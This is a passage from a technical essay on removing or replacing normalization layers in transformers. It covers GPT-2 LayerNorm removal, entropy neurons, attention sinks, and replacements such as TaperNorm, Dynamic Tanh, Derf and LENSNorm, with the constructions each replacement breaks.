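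The loss of 130.2 comes from three of 10,000 sequences. They contain combinations missing from the fine-tuning data, such as a newline followed by a tab. The loss on single tokens in them reaches 5 million. The median loss is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

A final normalization prevents losses of this size because, apart from a fixed bias, it keeps the logit of token t below √d·‖uₜ‖, which bounds the loss. With a constant divisor, a vector a thousand times too long produces logits a thousand times too large. Normalization therefore protects the model against rare inputs that make its vectors explode, a benefit that doesn't show up in the median loss.

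### Entropy neurons and attention sinks after removal

The entropy neurons remain after LayerNorm is removed, but they no longer work. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons still have large output weights, which point mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to very small changes in the logits. Replacing their activations with averages lowers entropy by more than 3 percent in the original model but has no measurable effect in the model without LayerNorm.

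One would expect a model that loses this hedge to become overconfident. GPT-2 Medium's average entropy fell from 2.86 in the original to 2.53 without LayerNorm, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. But entropy neurons don't explain all of the increase in loss from removing LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Small, disabling the three neurons in the control lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

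Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered its entropy from 2.396 to 2.358 in the control, which kept LayerNorm, and to 2.381 when LayerNorm was removed, so the model without LayerNorm was less confident than the control. Baroni and colleagues describe all their models without LayerNorm as significantly overconfident, which is misleading for GPT-2 XL.

Removing LayerNorm reduced attention sinks less than it reduced the very long vectors that accompany them. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the first token's vector grows in length from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Without LayerNorm, its length stays between roughly 300 and 500. The share of heads giving the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 percent. Most sinks therefore survived without the long vector or the radial scaling that would make it nearly constant.

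### Removing RMSNorm during training

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed RMSNorm while models were still learning from scratch. Their TaperNorm mixes RMSNorm with a fixed rescaling:

TaperNorm(x) = τ · g ⊙ x/r(x) + (1 − τ) · c · g′ ⊙ x.

Here r(x) is the root mean square of x, g and g′ are learned gains, and c is a constant chosen to make the two terms agree as closely as possible when the transition begins. The gate τ stays at 1 for the first 5 percent of training and then falls smoothly to 0, leaving a linear map.

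One experiment used models of 1 to 30 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Removing every RMSNorm except the last raised validation loss by 0.7 to 1.5 percent, and removing all of them raised it by 0.8 to 1.8 percent. In the largest model, the loss rose from 1.277 to 1.286 with the last RMSNorm kept and to 1.287 without it. When that model kept only the last RMSNorm, folding the fixed rescalings into the neighbouring weights made it generate text up to 18 percent faster.

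The final normalization needed a substitute during training. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the correct one leads by 2 logits, which gives a loss of 0.127. Without a final normalization, doubling the last vector doubles the lead and reduces the loss to 0.018. Training can therefore lower the loss on tokens the model already predicts correctly by lengthening their vectors, and logits grew rapidly when Kanavalau and colleagues did not prevent this. They suppressed the growth with the penalty λ(r(x) − s)², where s is a fixed target and λ sets the penalty's strength.

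Kanavalau and colleagues call the final normalization a scale anchor. It only prevents the model from becoming more confident by lengthening its last vector. A normalized model can still scale up all its logits by enlarging the final gain or the unembedding matrix.

They also tapered the LayerNorms in GPT-2. Removing the final LayerNorm as well as the internal ones changed the OpenWebText loss by less than 0.02 at every model size, and GPT-2 Large did slightly better without the final one. Entropy neurons act through the final normalization, so a model that can adapt apparently does almost as well without them. Their fully norm-free GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.65 on The Pile, so explosions like the one behind the 130.2 are avoidable.

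### Where a lost computation could go

A network without normalization can predict text nearly as well as GPT-2, so ordinary language modelling at that level doesn't require the constructions in the earlier sections. This doesn't show whether GPT-2 itself uses any of them, because fine-tuning adjusted all the weights after each removal and could have rebuilt lost computations using the softmaxes and GELUs. The surviving attention sinks suggest that some rebuilding took place.

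There is direct evidence that the original model's outputs depend on the varying divisor. Baroni and colleagues estimated each attention head's effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 Small while holding the final LayerNorm's divisor fixed. The average error was 49 percent of the average true effect, whereas the same estimate is exact in the model without LayerNorm.

Average loss can also hide large changes on a few tokens. A rise of 0.025 could mean that every token became slightly harder to predict, or that the loss rose by 2.5 on one token in a hundred. Tokens that depend on a rare computation, such as matching distant brackets, could be in that one percent. Heimersheim tested one benchmark, HellaSwag, where accuracy was 29.5 percent without LayerNorm and 30.0 percent in the control. But guessing gives 25 percent, so GPT-2 Small had little ability to lose on that benchmark. A better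 test would compare the two models on tasks that need the computation being studied, such as counting past items or hedging on repeated text.

The size and age of the models limit these removal experiments more seriously than GPT-2's use of LayerNorm. Folding the centring into GPT-2's weights turns it into an RMSNorm model, and the experiments remove the radial scaling that both operations share. But the largest RMSNorm model in these experiments has 30 million parameters, and no one seems to have removed normalization from a recent language model with billions. *DaMN* (Ryabykin, Zhelavskaya and colleagues, 2026) deletes normalization layers from larger vision models, such as ViT-B and Swin-B, to save time and energy.

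The claims have narrowed accordingly. The 2025 paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concludes only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance in these models. In their slides for that paper, Baroni, Khara and colleagues list as an open question whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

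### A tanh for each coordinate

Zhu, Chen and colleagues replaced normalization with another nonlinear function in *Transformers without Normalization* (2025). Their Dynamic Tanh, or DyT, is

DyT(x) = g ⊙ tanh(αx) + b,

where α is a single learned number per layer. It replaces every normalization, including the final one, and computes no mean or length.

The idea came from plots of LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs, which often look S-shaped in the deeper layers. Each token's points lie on a straight line with slope 1/σ (before the gain). But the most extreme inputs tend to belong to the longest vectors, which have the flattest lines, so the points from many tokens form a curve that levels off at both ends.

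The table compares RMSNorm with the two replacements, setting the constant divisor to 5 and α to 1/5.

| Input | RMSNorm | Constant divisor | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1, 3, 3) | (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6) | (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6) | (0.95, 0.20, 0.54, 0.54) |
| (90, 10, 30, 30) | (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6) | (18, 2, 6, 6) | (1.00, 0.96, 1.00, 1.00) |
| (90, 1, 3, 3) | (2.00, 0.02, 0.07, 0.07) | (18, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6) | (1.00, 0.20, 0.54, 0.54) |

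In the last row, only the first coordinate of the original vector is enlarged. RMSNorm then shrinks the other three, but neither replacement does. DyT is still nonlinear, but each output coordinate no longer depends on the whole vector. A constant divisor removes both the nonlinearity and that dependence. A successful DyT model therefore shows that a transformer can work without a shared divisor, but not that it can work without a nonlinearity at that point.

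*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm by cutting this dependence. Without gain and epsilon, an RMSNorm output yᵢ = xᵢ/r changes with its own input at the rate

(1/r)(1 − yᵢ²/d).

Replacing 1/r with a constant α and requiring that zero map to zero gives yᵢ = √d · tanh(αxᵢ/√d). Replacing the squares of all the other coordinates in RMSNorm's formula with a constant C instead gives √d · xᵢ/√(xᵢ² + C). The paper calls its function of this type DyISRU and finds that it treats outliers more like normalization does. Ni and colleagues obtained the same curve, up to scaling, from small normalized groups.

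### How well the replacements work

Sun, Canziani and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter DyT model predicted text about as well as its RMSNorm counterpart. According to *SCALAR* (2025), such results suggest that the main benefit of normalization may be squashing extreme values. But *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) describes DyT as fragile in deep networks. It proposes a tanh whose input range depends on the data, with exact statistics computed once per block, which restores some of the statistics that DyT removed. Training with this method was 1.6 percent faster on average than with RMSNorm.

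*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) presents Derf, the result of a search for better curves than DyT's tanh. Derf replaces tanh(αx) with erf(αx + s), where erf is a rescaled cumulative normal distribution, also S-shaped, and s is a learned shift. The paper reports better results than LayerNorm, RMSNorm and DyT in image recognition and generation, speech and DNA modelling. It attributes the gains mainly to better generalization, since Derf doesn't seem to fit the training data more closely.

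Liu, Ullah and Kumar (2026), in *LENS*, let training choose the function. A small network with 32 hidden neurons reads the whole vector x and outputs two numbers, a(x) and b(x), and the replacement for normalization is

LENSNorm(x)ᵢ = a(x) · xᵢ + b(x).

LayerNorm without gain and bias maps each entry x of a vector to ax + b, with a = 1/σ and b = −μ/σ. Unlike DyT, LENSNorm also depends on the whole vector, so its success wouldn't show that models can do without that dependence. In small vision transformers trained from scratch, LENSNorm reached 80.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 80.3 percent for LayerNorm, and 52.8 percent on CIFAR-100, against 51.2 percent for LayerNorm.

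The language experiments also replace softmax, so they can't isolate the effect of replacing normalization. A 14-million-parameter Pythia model trained from scratch had a validation perplexity of 64.7 with both replacements and 56.7 with neither. Starting from the trained baseline instead and training for another epoch lowered the perplexity with both replacements to 57.3. At 70 million parameters, the same procedure gave 31.0, compared with 30.5 for the baseline. Neither baseline got the extra epoch.

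Liu and colleagues also retrained the official 14-million-parameter Pythia model on a small part of its original data. Its validation perplexity improved from 98.0 to 92.5, but its accuracy at predicting the last word of passages in the LAMBADA benchmark fell from 12 percent to zero. They blame the limited retraining data for the drop. Studies that remove normalization could miss a similar drop if they measure only loss on text like the fine-tuning set.

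### Which constructions would fail

A construction can work with one replacement but not the other. In the table, the constant-divisor replacement includes centring, as in the GPT-2 experiments.

| Construction | Constant divisor | Tanh on each coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention from centred keys | works | fails |
| Every distinct key can rank first | fails | not guaranteed |
| XOR with no other activation | fails | works with new weights |
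| Confident answers to FIRST and PARITY at every length | fails | fails |
| Layer-norm hash | fails | fails |
| Two tokens that rescaling keeps apart | fails | works if α is large enough |
| Entropy neurons | fails | fails in general |
| Nearly constant vectors from massive activations | fails | fails |

Only the first row depends on centring. Dividing by a constant preserves centring, but tanh does not, even if its inputs have mean zero. For example, tanh maps (2, −1, −1) to (0.96, −0.76, −0.76), whose coordinates do not sum to zero. An attention head could still average by using a zero query.

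For XOR, tanh is stronger than ordinary normalization. It acts nonlinearly on each coordinate separately, so one wide layer can approximate any continuous function, which a single LayerNorm or RMSNorm cannot do. Tanh is no better at amplifying the answer to PARITY, because it multiplies a small signal by at most α times the gain. With fixed weights, that factor is too small for long enough strings.

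Without normalization, the hash fails because the position no longer cancels out. A count of 3 at position 50 gives the pair (0.06, 0.02), and a count of 2 at position 5 gives (0.4, 0.2). With a constant divisor of 1, a query equal to the first pair scores 0.004 against an identical key but 0.028 against the second pair, which is the wrong key. Tanh with α = 1 gives almost the same scores. RMSNorm would make both keys the same length, so the identical key would score higher.

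For these two tokens, tanh can replace radial scaling. It enlarges small coordinates while capping large ones, so it can lengthen the second token without lengthening the first. With α = 3 and the weights from the earlier example, the tokens settle about 139° apart. If α is 2 or less, the second token's first coordinate shrinks to zero and the separation disappears.

An entropy neuron relies on the shared divisor to shrink components it doesn't write to. With tanh, it could at most push the coordinates it writes to onto the flat part of the curve. Without the shared divisor, massive activations also no longer suppress small coordinates. With α = 1, for example, tanh turns (300, 400, 2, −1) into (1, 1, 0.96, −0.76). The attention sinks in the 7-billion-parameter DyT model must therefore have formed some other way.
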